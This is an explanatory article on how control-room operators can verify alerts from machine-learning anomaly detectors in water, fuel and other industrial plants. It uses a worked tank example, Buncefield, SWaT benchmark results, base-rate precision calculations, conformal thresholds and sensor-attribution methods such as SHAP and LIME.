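# Explainable AI for anomaly detection in critical national infrastructure: how operators can verify machine-generated alerts

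## What an anomaly alert claims and what it means to verify it

Critical national infrastructure means the facilities and systems a country needs to function, such as electricity, water, gas and transport. Much of it is run by industrial control systems, which consist of the computers, sensors and actuators that operate a physical process. A sensor measures a quantity such as level, flow or pressure, and an actuator changes the state of equipment such as a pump, valve or breaker. Industrial control systems belong to a wider class of equipment called operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, stresses that OT logic, unlike office computing, acts directly on the physical world, so an error can kill people, damage the environment or stop production.

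Traditional control-room alarms sound when a single reading crosses a fixed limit. An anomaly detector instead uses a model of normal behaviour, usually learned from the plant's own past data, and raises an alert when readings depart from that behaviour by more than a threshold. It can detect combinations of readings that no fixed limit covers, such as a pump running while its flow stays at zero. Explainable AI methods attach reasons to the model's output.

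Those reasons matter because the operator, the person in the control room who runs the process, decides whether to shut a valve, call a technician or carry on, and is accountable for what happens next. A bare score gives the operator nothing to check. Yet *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) points out that most machine-learning detectors researchers have proposed for control systems report only whether the plant as a whole is normal or anomalous. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) similarly argues that staff using a black-box detector struggle to find the root cause quickly, when delay can be dangerous.

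### From the sensor to the screen

A level sensor on a water tank converts the height of the water into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer close to the equipment, samples the signal and converts it to metres. The controller compares the result with the target level and sends commands to the actuators to open a valve or start a pump, for example. It also sends the reading over the plant network to a supervisory computer, which shows it on the control-room display, checks it against the alarm limits and stores it with a time stamp in a database called the data historian. The anomaly detector typically takes its input from the historian or from the network that feeds it.

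A false sensor reading can affect the controller, the operator and the detector at once. Fung and colleagues study an attacker who replaces a sensor's readings with chosen values for a period of time. The controller responds to the false values as if they were true, and the effect spreads through the process until, for example, a tank overflows. Meanwhile, the operator sees the same false values on the screen, and the detector receives them through the same sensor and network. The detector may detect that the readings are inconsistent with one another, but it has no independent view of the plant.

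### A tank whose level does not move

A hypothetical tank has vertical sides and a cross-section of 1.5 square metres. The display shows 2.5 cubic metres of water an hour flowing in and 2.0 flowing out. The tank overflows at 1.20 m. The displayed level has been exactly 0.80 m for the last 12 minutes. The detector raises an alert with the message that the level reading is false.

At the displayed flow rates, the tank gains 0.5 cubic metres an hour. Its area is 1.5 square metres, so the level should rise by a third of a metre an hour, or 5.6 mm a minute. In 12 minutes the tank should have gained 100 litres and risen by 6.7 cm. If the flow meters are right and the level was 0.80 m when the display stopped moving, the water is now at about 0.87 m and will reach the rim in another 60 minutes. An alarm with a fixed limit above 0.80 m will not go off during this time, because the reading it checks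 stays at 0.80 m.

Something close to this happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the report on the causes by Britain's regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, a tank had been filling with petrol since the previous evening when its level display "flatlined" at 03:05, and it kept filling. The three alarms that depended on the gauge could not sound because the reading stayed below their limits. Control room staff routinely relied on alarms. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people.

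The gauging system at Buncefield already had a function that might have helped. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the operator could enter a tank's intended movement, and the system would compare it with the actual movement and, optionally, raise an alarm if the two differed. It appears that nobody had set this up correctly for the tank in question. An alert that a level reading is false need not involve machine learning, but a learned detector could make such comparisons across hundreds of readings without an engineer having to specify each one.

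### How a detector arrives at an alert

Detectors come in several designs. The one that matters most here works by prediction, and Fung and colleagues describe its usual form. Engineers first record the plant while it is running normally. They then train a model, often a neural network, to predict the next state of the plant from a window of past states, where a state is the full set of sensor and actuator values at one moment. In operation the model takes the last *h* states and outputs a predicted value for every sensor and actuator. The detector compares these predictions with what the instruments actually report and adds up the differences. A common way of doing so is to square them:

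*E* = Σ ( (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ )²

Here *x*ᵢ is the observed value of reading *i*, *x̂*ᵢ is its predicted value, and *s*ᵢ is the typical size of the prediction error for that reading on normal data. Dividing by *s*ᵢ puts errors in metres and errors in cubic metres an hour on a common scale. If *E* exceeds a threshold, the detector flags an anomaly.

Suppose the tank's detector reads the level and the two flows once a minute, and its typical errors are 2 mm for the level and 0.05 cubic metres an hour for each flow. The model has learned that the level rises when more water comes in than goes out, so it predicts a rise of 5.6 mm over the next minute, but the display shows no rise. That error is 2.8 times the typical size and contributes 7.7 to the sum. Small errors on the two flows might add 1.0 between them, for a total score of 8.7. On normal data each of the three terms averages about 1,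 so the total is usually near 3. If the engineers have set the threshold at 7, this score exceeds it. Noise will occasionally push the score over 7 in an ordinary minute, so suppose also that the detector raises an alert only after 12 consecutive minutes over the threshold.

The prediction starts from the displayed level, so the error stays at 5.6 mm a minute instead of building up as the real water rises. If the model had learned to rely on the level's recent trend rather than on the flows, it would predict 0.80 m once its window contained only 0.80 m readings, and the score would return to normal while the tank was still filling. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that all is well. Autoencoders, another common design, compress and rebuild the readings, and treat a poor rebuild as a sign of trouble. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes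 that they can also miss anomalies, because they can rebuild anomalous input too well, which shrinks the error they depend on.

The usual reason for not training a classifier on examples of attacks, given by Fung and colleagues, is that attack data from control systems are rare and generalise poorly. Most plants have no recorded attack to learn from, and the public examples come largely from testbeds. At two of these in Singapore, the SWaT water treatment plant and the WADI water distribution system, staff deliberately manipulated the equipment and logged what they did. Fung and colleagues count 47 attacks in the two datasets together, and they had to generate 286 further anomalies in a simulated chemical plant to get more variety. A classifier trained on these data would learn about particular attacks on particular plants. It would also need a list of the fault types to expect, which owners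 often cannot supply.

Hand-written rules are the older alternative. Sarad Venugopalan, a researcher at the University of Bristol, argued against them in an interview with Flaig, in *‘Explainable AI’ could protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks*, because the number of possible states quickly becomes too large. Thirty-two on-off sensors have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations (the article prints 4.3 million). This is a good argument against listing states one by one, but a weaker one against rules that relate quantities to each other. For example, the rule that water in minus water out equals the change in storage covers every possible state of the tank.

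Training a model on normal data alone avoids the need for attack data, which is scarce. The resulting model can measure how unusual a set of readings is, but its training included no examples of what causes unusual readings.

### Four claims in one alert

An alert that reaches an operator can contain up to four claims:

1. The readings are abnormal.
2. This component is the source.
3. This is the cause: a fault, an attack or a legitimate change of operation.
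4. This action is right.

The tank alert states only that the level reading is false, which is a claim about the source. It implies that the readings are abnormal, but the operator must determine the cause and decide what to do, probably within the hour. One claim can be wrong when another is right, so it helps to examine them separately.

Of the claims an alert makes, the detector measures only abnormality, which here means difference from the training data. If engineers recorded that data in summer, the detector may flag the first cold week as abnormal. If they replaced a pump last month, it may flag every day since. An operator can accept that a pattern is new and still have no reason to think anything is wrong.

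The detector does not have enough information to support the claim about the source. In the tank case, the three instrument readings are inconsistent because the level should rise given the measured flows, but it does not. A false level reading would explain this. So would an inflow meter that reads 2.5 when the true flow is 2.0, or an outflow meter that reads 2.0 when the true flow is 2.5. With either meter fault, the tank is in balance and the level reading of 0.80 m is correct. A leak of half a cubic metre an hour would also explain the readings, with every instrument working correctly. In all four cases the prediction error appears on the level, because the level is what the model failed to predict.

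Even when an alert identifies the right source, the cause may still be unclear. A level signal can stand still because the sensor has jammed, an intruder is feeding the controller a constant value, or a technician has frozen the signal during a calibration and forgotten to tell the control room. At Buncefield the cause was a faulty gauge, which had stuck intermittently since August of that year. The three causes look alike on the display but need very different responses. A jammed sensor calls for maintenance, an intruder for the security team and perhaps for isolating part of the network, and a calibration for a phone call.

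The action also needs verifying. Shutting the inlet prevents an overflow, but it is risky if the inflow meter is the faulty instrument and the tank really does hold water to 0.80 m. At that level the tank holds 1.2 cubic metres, which lasts 36 minutes at an outflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour. An operator who shuts the inlet and waits for a technician would then run the tank dry sooner than it would have overflowed, by the alert's own account, if the operator had done nothing. Whether an action is right depends on how much harm it would do if the alert is wrong, and the detector's score does not measure that.

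All four claims assume that the displayed data match the plant, though alerts rarely state this. The tank alert implies that one reading is wrong, an inference that relies on the other two being right. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents that a control system may face, whether sent to disguise unauthorised changes or to cause operators to take inappropriate actions. False data can serve the second purpose by triggering a misleading alert. For example, an attacker who wanted to cut off the supply from this tank could leave the level sensor alone and raise the displayed inflow from 2.0 to 2.5. The detector would attribute the anomaly to the level, and an operator who trusted the alert would close the valve. The control-room checks cover what operators can do about a manipulated display.

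### Explanation, attribution and verification

An explanation is anything attached to an alert that gives reasons for it, such as a broken rule, a comparison with an earlier event or a written account. An attribution is a kind of explanation that gives each sensor and actuator a score for how much it contributed to the detector's output. Fung and colleagues similarly use "attribution" for identifying the inputs responsible for a particular output and "explanation" for any account of how a model behaves. Because each input in a control system usually corresponds to a physical component, they suggest that operators can use high scores to decide which components to inspect, but their own results on how often these are the right components are discouraging.

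Verification means testing the alert's claims against evidence that would look different if the alert were wrong. An attribution by itself does not meet that standard. SHAP and LIME, the two most widely used attribution methods, probe a trained model to estimate how each input affected its output. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) states that such methods describe associations within a fitted predictor and do not by themselves establish causal relevance or correctness. An explanation can be faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its output, even when that output is wrong. For example, *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* observes that autoencoders can react to irrelevant correlations. A faithful explanation of such a reaction would accurately point to something irrelevant.

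In the tank example, a stuck level sensor and an inflow meter that reads half a cubic metre too high give the model the same input (level 0.80, inflow 2.5, outflow 2.0) once its window holds only the last few minutes. The model therefore produces the same score in both cases, and an attribution method produces the same ranking, apart from any random sampling in the method. The explanation is equally persuasive whether the alert is right or wrong. To tell the two cases apart, an operator needs independent evidence, meaning evidence that has not passed through the same instruments, network or model as the alert.

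Work on explained alerts has not always distinguished between these ideas. An early statement of the aim that operators should use explanations to verify a machine's recommendations came from the University of Bristol in 2024, when Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu presented *WaXAI* at a security workshop in Singapore. In announcing the work, the university described explanations as a way for operators to "understand and verify AI recommendations" before critical decisions. Venugopalan's reason was that the staff who use the recommendation, not the AI, are held accountable for the decision.

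The system combines two detectors with a set of explainers. One detector, ECOD, estimates the distribution of each reading's values and flags those far out in the tails. The other, DeepSVDD, trains a neural network to map normal data into a small region and flags whatever falls outside it. Neither predicts the next state. Given the tank's readings one moment at a time, ECOD would not flag 0.80 m, because the level is ordinary and only its duration is unusual.

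Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports results on the SWaT data, which comprise 946,722 records, 5.77% of them from periods of attack. Together, the detectors flagged 40 of 41 attacks. (Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in SWaT.) ECOD caught more attacks than DeepSVDD but raised more false alerts. DeepSVDD caught some attacks that ECOD missed, so the researchers advise owners to run both. That makes sense for catching attacks, but it also means the operator receives false alerts from both detectors.

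Whenever either detector flagged an anomaly, the researchers explained it with SHAP, LIME, accumulated local effects and, for DeepSVDD only, integrated gradients, which requires a model with gradients. Franco de la Peña and colleagues class this approach as actionable because it adds up the scores for each sensor, which directs the operator to a component. They also class its explanations as leaving out the order of events, which is a limitation if the anomaly is a level that has stopped moving.

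The university's announcement and the paper's abstract describe the comparison of explainers differently, and the difference matters to a buyer. The announcement refers to insights into which models best aid human understanding. The abstract offers only an indication of which ones "worked better in our experiments" and does not mention operators. Showing that a model aids human understanding would require testing it with people.

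The planned score for explanations raises a similar worry. The university said it was still developing the score, which would measure the "perceived correctness and confidence" of explanations to help operators gauge their reliability. But perceived correctness depends on the reader's impression, and a reader would presumably give the explanation the same score in both tank cases above, although the alert is wrong in one of them. Such a score could help improve the wording of messages, but using it to decide whether to act could encourage overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

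The practical argument that the Bristol researchers put to Flaig is the more defensible part of their case. A large plant may have thousands of sensors and actuators, and an explanation lets the operator examine one location instead of all of them. This speeds up verification, provided that somebody then checks that location. For the tank, "level sensor" is enough to send a technician to measure the water with a tape. A level of about 0.87 m would support the alert, and 0.80 m would refute it.

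## Working out how often an alert will be right

Before anyone fetches the tape, the operator can estimate how likely the tank alert is to be true. The estimate depends on how often level readings go wrong at this plant and how well the detector performs. If real faults are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alerts.

The detection rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false-alert rate is how often the detector raises an alert when nothing is wrong, which engineers may give per reading or per day. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is the figure an operator needs when looking at an alert. It depends on both rates and on how common real events are, so nobody can give a detector's precision without knowing where it will run.

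### The odds behind one alert

Suppose the tank's level reading goes false once in 100 days, and the detector catches 90% of such events but raises one false alert a day. Over 100 days, it will raise an average of 0.9 true alerts and 100 false ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, meaning that about one alert in 112 is true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

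odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alert if the event is real, divided by the probability of an alert if it is not. Applying the rule means dividing the 100 days into 12-minute windows, because the detector needs 12 minutes to raise an alert. One of the 12,000 windows contains the event, so the odds of the event before an alert are 1 to 11,999. About one normal window in 120 contains a false alert, a probability of 0.0083. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.0083, or 108, and the odds that an alert is right are 108 / 11,999, or 0.009, as before. The window length does not affect this result, because halving it doubles both the odds against the event and the likelihood ratio.

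A likelihood ratio of 108 is strong evidence, and this detector raises no alert in more than 99% of normal windows, but its precision is low because real events are rare. If they filled 5.77% of the tank's windows, as attacks do in the SWaT records, its precision would be 87%. A buyer who sees a precision figure from a benchmark should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates behind it, then recalculate precision using the rate of real events at their own plant.

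| Assumption changed | True alerts in 100 days | False alerts in 100 days | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Detection rate 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| One real event in 10 days | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| One real event a year | 0.25 | 100 | 0.2% |
| One false alert a week | 0.9 | 14.3 | 5.9% |
| One false alert a month | 0.9 | 3.3 | 21% |
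| One false alert in 100 days | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are true by only a tenth of a percentage point. The frequency of real events affects that share as much as the frequency of false alerts does, but the owner doesn't want more faults, so the way to improve it is to reduce false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only one false alert every 111 days.

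The frequency of real events is usually the least certain input. If an owner has seen one false level in 100 days, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one event in about 11 years to one in 18 days. Precision would then lie anywhere between 0.02% and 4.8%, so even at the top of that range about 19 alerts in 20 are false.

Precision also differs between the claims an alert makes. If an intruder causes one in a hundred of the tank's false levels, only about one in 11,000 alerts worded as attack warnings will be true.

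### Setting the threshold

The owner controls the false-alert rate mainly through the threshold. Fung and colleagues follow what they describe as common practice: they keep back 20% of the normal data for validation and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the error on that data. A detector that takes one reading a second takes 86,400 a day, so about 43 normal readings a day would cross this threshold. Their neural-network detectors caught between 86 and 113 of 156 manipulations at this setting. Two simpler statistical detectors caught very few, so the researchers lowered the threshold for those to the 99.5th percentile, which would let 432 normal readings a day cross it at the same reading rate.

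Even these detection counts may overstate performance, because the researchers counted a manipulation as detected if any reading in its labelled period crossed the threshold. A ten-minute attack contains 600 one-second readings. If the attack had no effect on the plant and crossings were independent, at least one reading would still cross the 99.95th percentile 26% of the time and the 99.5th percentile 95% of the time. Real crossings cluster, so the true figures are lower, but a buyer should ask how many attacks a detector would have detected by chance.

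Crossings cluster, so owners can merge neighbouring ones into a single alert. If the 43 daily crossings come in runs of about ten, merging leaves about four alerts a day. The merging period should be short, or crossings from a new fault will join an alert that the operator has already dismissed.

A persistence rule requires the score to stay high for some time. Control engineers call this an on-delay, and the international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers it among the basic attributes of an alarm. The tank detector alerts only after the score has stayed above 7 for 12 consecutive minutes. If its three errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the score will exceed 7 in about 7% of ordinary minutes, or 100 minutes a day. If the noise is also independent from one minute to the next, the chance of the score exceeding 7 in 12 given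 consecutive minutes is about 2 in 100 trillion.

Yet the example assumes one false alert a day. Noise cannot explain those alerts, so they must come from harmless conditions that persist, such as a flow meter that reads slightly high after cleaning. A longer delay would remove few of them. It would also leave less time to respond, since the existing 12-minute delay already uses a sixth of the 72 minutes between the level freezing and the tank overflowing.

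Strict persistence can also miss real events. If a fault pushes the score over the threshold in 95% of minutes, independently, the chance that all of the first 12 minutes are over it is only 54%. Requiring any 10 of the 12 raises the chance of an alert to 98%, and noise alone will still almost never trigger one.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from held-out normal data in a way that bounds the false-alert rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. Engineers train the detector, score a separate set of *n* normal readings with it, and rank each new reading's score against those calibration scores:

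*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags a reading when *p* is no greater than a chosen level α. The chance of flagging a normal reading is at most α if the calibration readings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. In practice the threshold is very close to the ordinary percentile, but this method adds a guarantee with explicit conditions.

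One condition of the guarantee is that the scoring rule stays fixed after training. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, do not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not hold for them. Their list includes ECOD, one of the two detectors in the Bristol system.

The amount of normal data also limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so an owner who will tolerate one false crossing in six months needs about six months of calibration data, whatever the sampling rate, on top of the data used for training. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected, but an owner normally collects one and uses it for months. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that makes the bound hold for the actual set with, say, 90% confidence, but it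 causes the detector to miss more real anomalies.

None of this bounds precision, because α limits only the share of normal readings that the detector flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead targets the share of flagged readings that are normal. It sorts the *p*-values of *m* readings, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most *k*/*m* times the target share of false alerts, and flags the *k* readings with the smallest *p*-values. With a target of 20%, Hennhöfer and colleagues detected 99% of the anomalies in a public dataset from the space shuttle, and 18% of their flags were false.

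Rare events make this much harder. For the tank, with one event among 12,000 windows and the same 20% target, the procedure would flag the event on its own only if its *p* were 1/60,000 or less. A *p* that small requires 60,000 windows of calibration data, or 500 days. An owner with a month of clean data cannot achieve high precision by using better statistics.

A conformal martingale makes better use of evidence that builds up over successive readings. It keeps a running total of the evidence against normality. The total starts at 1, and in one version each new reading multiplies it by 0.5/√*p*. A reading with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so three in a row take it to 125, while a perfectly ordinary reading with *p* = 1 halves it. If each *p* is valid given the ones before it, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 while the plant is normal. Successive readings from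 a tank are unlikely to meet that validity condition without further work, because each one resembles the last.

### When the plant drifts

Exchangeability fails in most plants sooner or later. Pumps wear, sensors age, operators change their routines, and winter comes. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give a bound that still holds in these conditions:

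P(false alert) ≤ α + Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (Σ *w*ᵢ + 1)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the detector gives to past score *i*, and *d*ᵢ, also from 0 to 1, measures how much the probability distribution of the whole sequence changes if the new score and score *i* swap places. If the data are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and the bound is α. If drift raises every *d*ᵢ to 0.01, a bound of 0.001 rises to about 0.011. Owners usually cannot measure *d*ᵢ, so they know that the guarantee has weakened but not by how much.

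Martinez Gil and colleagues at IBM Research respond by learning the weights as data arrive, so that past errors resembling the current ones count for more. However, down-weighting old data shrinks the effective calibration set, which raises the smallest attainable *p*. The method also assumes that the past data are mostly normal. If a level sensor stays stuck for long enough, its errors enter the history and begin to look normal. Hennhöfer and colleagues also note that reweighting cannot help with conditions absent from the calibration data.

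Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested conformal thresholds on several years of SWaT data. Their detector predicts the plant's 51 sensor and actuator signals every ten seconds, and they calibrated it on sudden rises in the error score. They set α at 0.001, the strictest level their short run of normal data would support, which means about nine false alerts a day. On the 2015 data, the detector caught 20 of 41 attacks with this setting. It caught 15, with four times the false-alert rate, when they used a conventional threshold chosen to maximise the F1 score, a benchmark measure that combines precision with the share of attack readings flagged.

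The F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.03, even though the new threshold did better on the two measures that matter to an operator, attacks detected and false alerts. A detector gets a higher F1 score for flagging every moment of a long attack, and one attack accounts for more than 40% of the attack data. A simple autoencoder scored 0.72 while detecting only five attacks. A buyer should instead ask how many separate attacks the detector found and how many false alerts it raised per day.

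Even the improved result would give poor precision in service. If real events occurred once every 100 days, about half were detected, and there were nine false alerts a day, roughly one alert in 1,800 would be true. Koistinen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that industrial users may find even one false alert in six months excessive. That is about a thousand times lower than the false alert rate in their own result.

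When the researchers ran the 2015 detector on six days of normal operation from 2017, it raised three to four alerts an hour, about ten times the calibrated rate, and the same few sensors kept triggering it. Recalibrating the threshold on the 2017 data brought the false-alert rate back to its target on data from 2019, but detection did not recover. Retraining the whole model on the 2017 data also controlled false alerts but left detection poor. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed as well as its readings. The 2019 data contain only 11 attacks, too few to show how far detection fell. After recalibration, a low false-alert rate can mean that the detector is working well or that it no longer detects much, so monitoring for drift needs to cover missed events too.

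### How many alerts an operator can handle

The process industries have limits for alarm rates, which also apply to alerts that a detector sends to the control room. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles them from the American standard ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The target in steady operation is about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. More than two in ten minutes is poor. More than ten is a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five per ten minutes, and the system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, 2024) have since appeared in new editions, so anyone writing a contract should take the figures from those.

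Many control rooms have missed the target of averaging less than one alarm per ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals met it. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, more research on operators is needed to validate the published targets.

One alarm per ten minutes is 144 a day. The tank detector's daily false alert takes up less than 1% of that allowance, and the nine a day from Koistinen and colleagues' detector take up about 6%. The limits measure workload, so a detector can meet them even if almost every alert it raises is false. Drift can cause three or four alerts an hour, which would take up at least half the allowance before counting any conventional alarms.

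When alarm rates go far above the limits, operators can miss signs of an accident. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, a lightning strike upset the process and alarms arrived every two or three seconds for hours. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused an explosion. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before that. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, warns that at ten alarms a minute operators soon abandon the alarm list. It also describes a petrochemical plant where a single alarm sounded 921 times in a week. A detector can add to the flood of alarms during a real upset, because the upset disturbs many readings at once.

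These cases are about overload, and many of the alarms at Milford Haven were presumably genuine, so they are weaker evidence about a detector that raises one alert a day and is nearly always wrong. IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms in steady operation stop believing them and get used to ignoring them, but it gives no figures for how response changes with precision. *Design of Gaze-based Alarm Acknowledgement by Parameter Characteristics*, by Herdt, Lau and colleagues, gives none either. It reports that 24 students monitoring a simulated chemical plant preferred a display that muted alarms they could anticipate. This finding is about nuisance, and the study did not vary how often the alarms were false.

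True tank alerts come about 111 days apart. If five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will see a true alert about every 18 months, with more than a hundred false ones in between. Operators who conclude from this that the alert is usually wrong are right, but there is a danger that they will also stop checking it.

The alert can still be useful despite its low precision. If a tape measurement takes 15 minutes, the owner spends about 28 hours on checks for each real event found, which is worthwhile if the tank holds petrol but not if an overflow would only wet the floor. At odds of 111 to 1 against a real event, closing the inlet without checking makes sense only if an overflow would do more than 111 times the harm of a needless closure. For the alert to become more likely true than false, the operator needs further evidence that is over 111 times as likely to appear if the level reading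 is false as if it is correct.

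## Ranking the sensors and actuators behind an alert

The operator has to decide where in the plant to look before gathering further evidence. The tank has only three instruments, so the operator can check them all. In a larger plant, attribution methods can narrow the search by ranking the components. The rankings help, but less than early reports suggested. In the main test of these methods, the component that researchers had manipulated had the largest error in fewer than four in ten detected cases.

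### What the scores measure

The simplest method ranks sensors and actuators by raw prediction error, which the detector has already calculated and summed to get the alert's score. In the tank alert, the level contributes 7.7 to the score of 8.7 and the two flows about 0.5 each, so the level ranks first. The top-ranked reading is the one the model predicted least accurately, but it may come from a healthy instrument reacting to a fault elsewhere.

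Counterfactual replacement measures how far the score falls when a normal value takes the place of one reading:

*a*ⱼ = *E*(observed readings) − *E*(observed readings with *j* set to a normal value)

The result depends on the baseline, the normal value that replaces each reading. Fung and colleagues used each reading's average over normal operation. Replacing one reading at a time can miss joint effects. If two sensors report the same false value, correcting only one may barely change the score.

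SHAP deals with joint effects by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the readings:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

There are *n* readings, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out reading *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the readings in *S* have their observed values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction weights each set so that the formula averages the effect of adding reading *i* over every possible order of adding the readings. The scores add up to the model's output for the observed data minus its output for the baseline.

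A calculation with two of the tank's readings, inflow and level, shows how this works. The outflow stays at 2.0 cubic metres an hour, and *v* is the level's term in the detector's score, found by dividing the gap between the predicted and displayed rise by 2 mm and squaring the result. The baseline is a normal minute with an inflow of 2.25 cubic metres an hour and a rise of 2.8 mm, which makes *v* zero. Replacing only the inflow with its observed value of 2.5 increases the predicted rise to 5.6 mm while the displayed rise stays at 2.8 mm, so *v* is 1.9. Replacing only the level with its observed value gives a displayed rise of zero against a predicted 2.8 mm, so *v* is again 1.9. With both observed values, *v* is 7.7. The inflow therefore adds 1.9 if it is replaced first and 5.8 if it is replaced second, an average of 3.9, and the level's average is the same.

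Other normal minutes give different answers:

| Normal minute used as baseline | Score with observed inflow only | Score with observed level only | Score with both | SHAP value of inflow | SHAP value of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow 2.0, level steady | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Inflow 2.25, level rising 2.8 mm | 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Inflow 2.5, level rising 5.6 mm | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |

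All three baselines describe ordinary operation, and the arithmetic is right in every row. But a technician would check the inflow meter first using the first baseline and the level sensor first using the last. SHAP software usually averages over a background sample of past data, and the mix of operating conditions in that sample can decide which component ranks first, so a buyer should ask what the sample contains.

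LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A reading's score is its coefficient in that formula. A linear formula cannot express that a steady level is normal at one inflow and abnormal at another. LEMNA, a method designed for security applications, also uses altered copies but fits a mixture of linear formulas. It adds a penalty that pushes neighbouring inputs, such as successive readings from one sensor, towards similar coefficients.

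The remaining methods use the model's gradients, which describe how its output responds to a very small change in each input. A saliency map, in the version that Fung and colleagues used, multiplies each reading by the gradient of the error with respect to that reading. In the tank, raising the inflow by 0.01 cubic metres an hour would add about 0.3 to the level's term, and lowering the outflow by the same amount would do the same. Integrated gradients extends this from a tiny change to the whole distance between a baseline *b* and the observed input *x*:

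*IG*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*E*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight line from *b* to *x*

For the two tank readings, it gives the same scores as SHAP with each of the three baselines, so the choice of baseline matters just as much.

| Method | Access to the model | Reference data | Random sampling | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | Its predictions | None | No | None |
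| Counterfactual replacement | Ability to run it | Baseline | No | About one run per reading |
| LIME | Ability to run it | None | Yes | Many runs |
| SHAP | Ability to run it | Background sample | Yes | Many runs, often thousands |
| LEMNA | Ability to run it | None | Yes | Many runs |
| Saliency map | Internal gradients | None | No | One gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | Internal gradients | Baseline | No | About 200 gradient calculations |

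Operators may be unable to use the gradient methods if a vendor supplies the detector as a sealed product, because these methods need access to the model. Explanations can also be slow to compute. Fung and colleagues warn that their published code can take between 20 minutes and two hours to explain one SWaT attack. That run applies saliency, SHAP and LEMNA at 150 successive moments under each of two timing strategies, which works out at 4 to 24 seconds per moment.

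### How often the rankings find the right component

Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the few largest prediction errors pointed to the right place in eight of ten SWaT attacks, and Hwang and Lee had success with the two attacks they tried. Fung and colleagues suspected that such small samples were misleading, so they tested 156 manipulations, counting each falsified sensor or actuator in an attack as one manipulation. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI, and 89 from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant.

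The researchers trained five detectors. Two were statistical methods. AR predicts each reading from its own past, and PASAD measures how far each reading's recent pattern has departed from normal. The other three were neural networks that predict the plant's next state from its last 50 states. One was a convolutional network (CNN), and two were recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM). The researchers compared raw-error ranking with eight attribution methods, the six others in the table above and two variants of the gradient methods.

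The researchers began with an artificial benchmark. They changed one reading in normal data by two standard deviations, so that it was the only source of error, and checked where it appeared in each ranking. For the CNN on SWaT, the altered reading ranked 16th on average by raw error, but about third with saliency maps and SHAP and fourth with LEMNA. Integrated gradients and the other refinements of saliency maps did no better than the plain version. The researchers suggest that no single baseline, or sample of baselines, represents normal operation well, which is consistent with the tank calculation.

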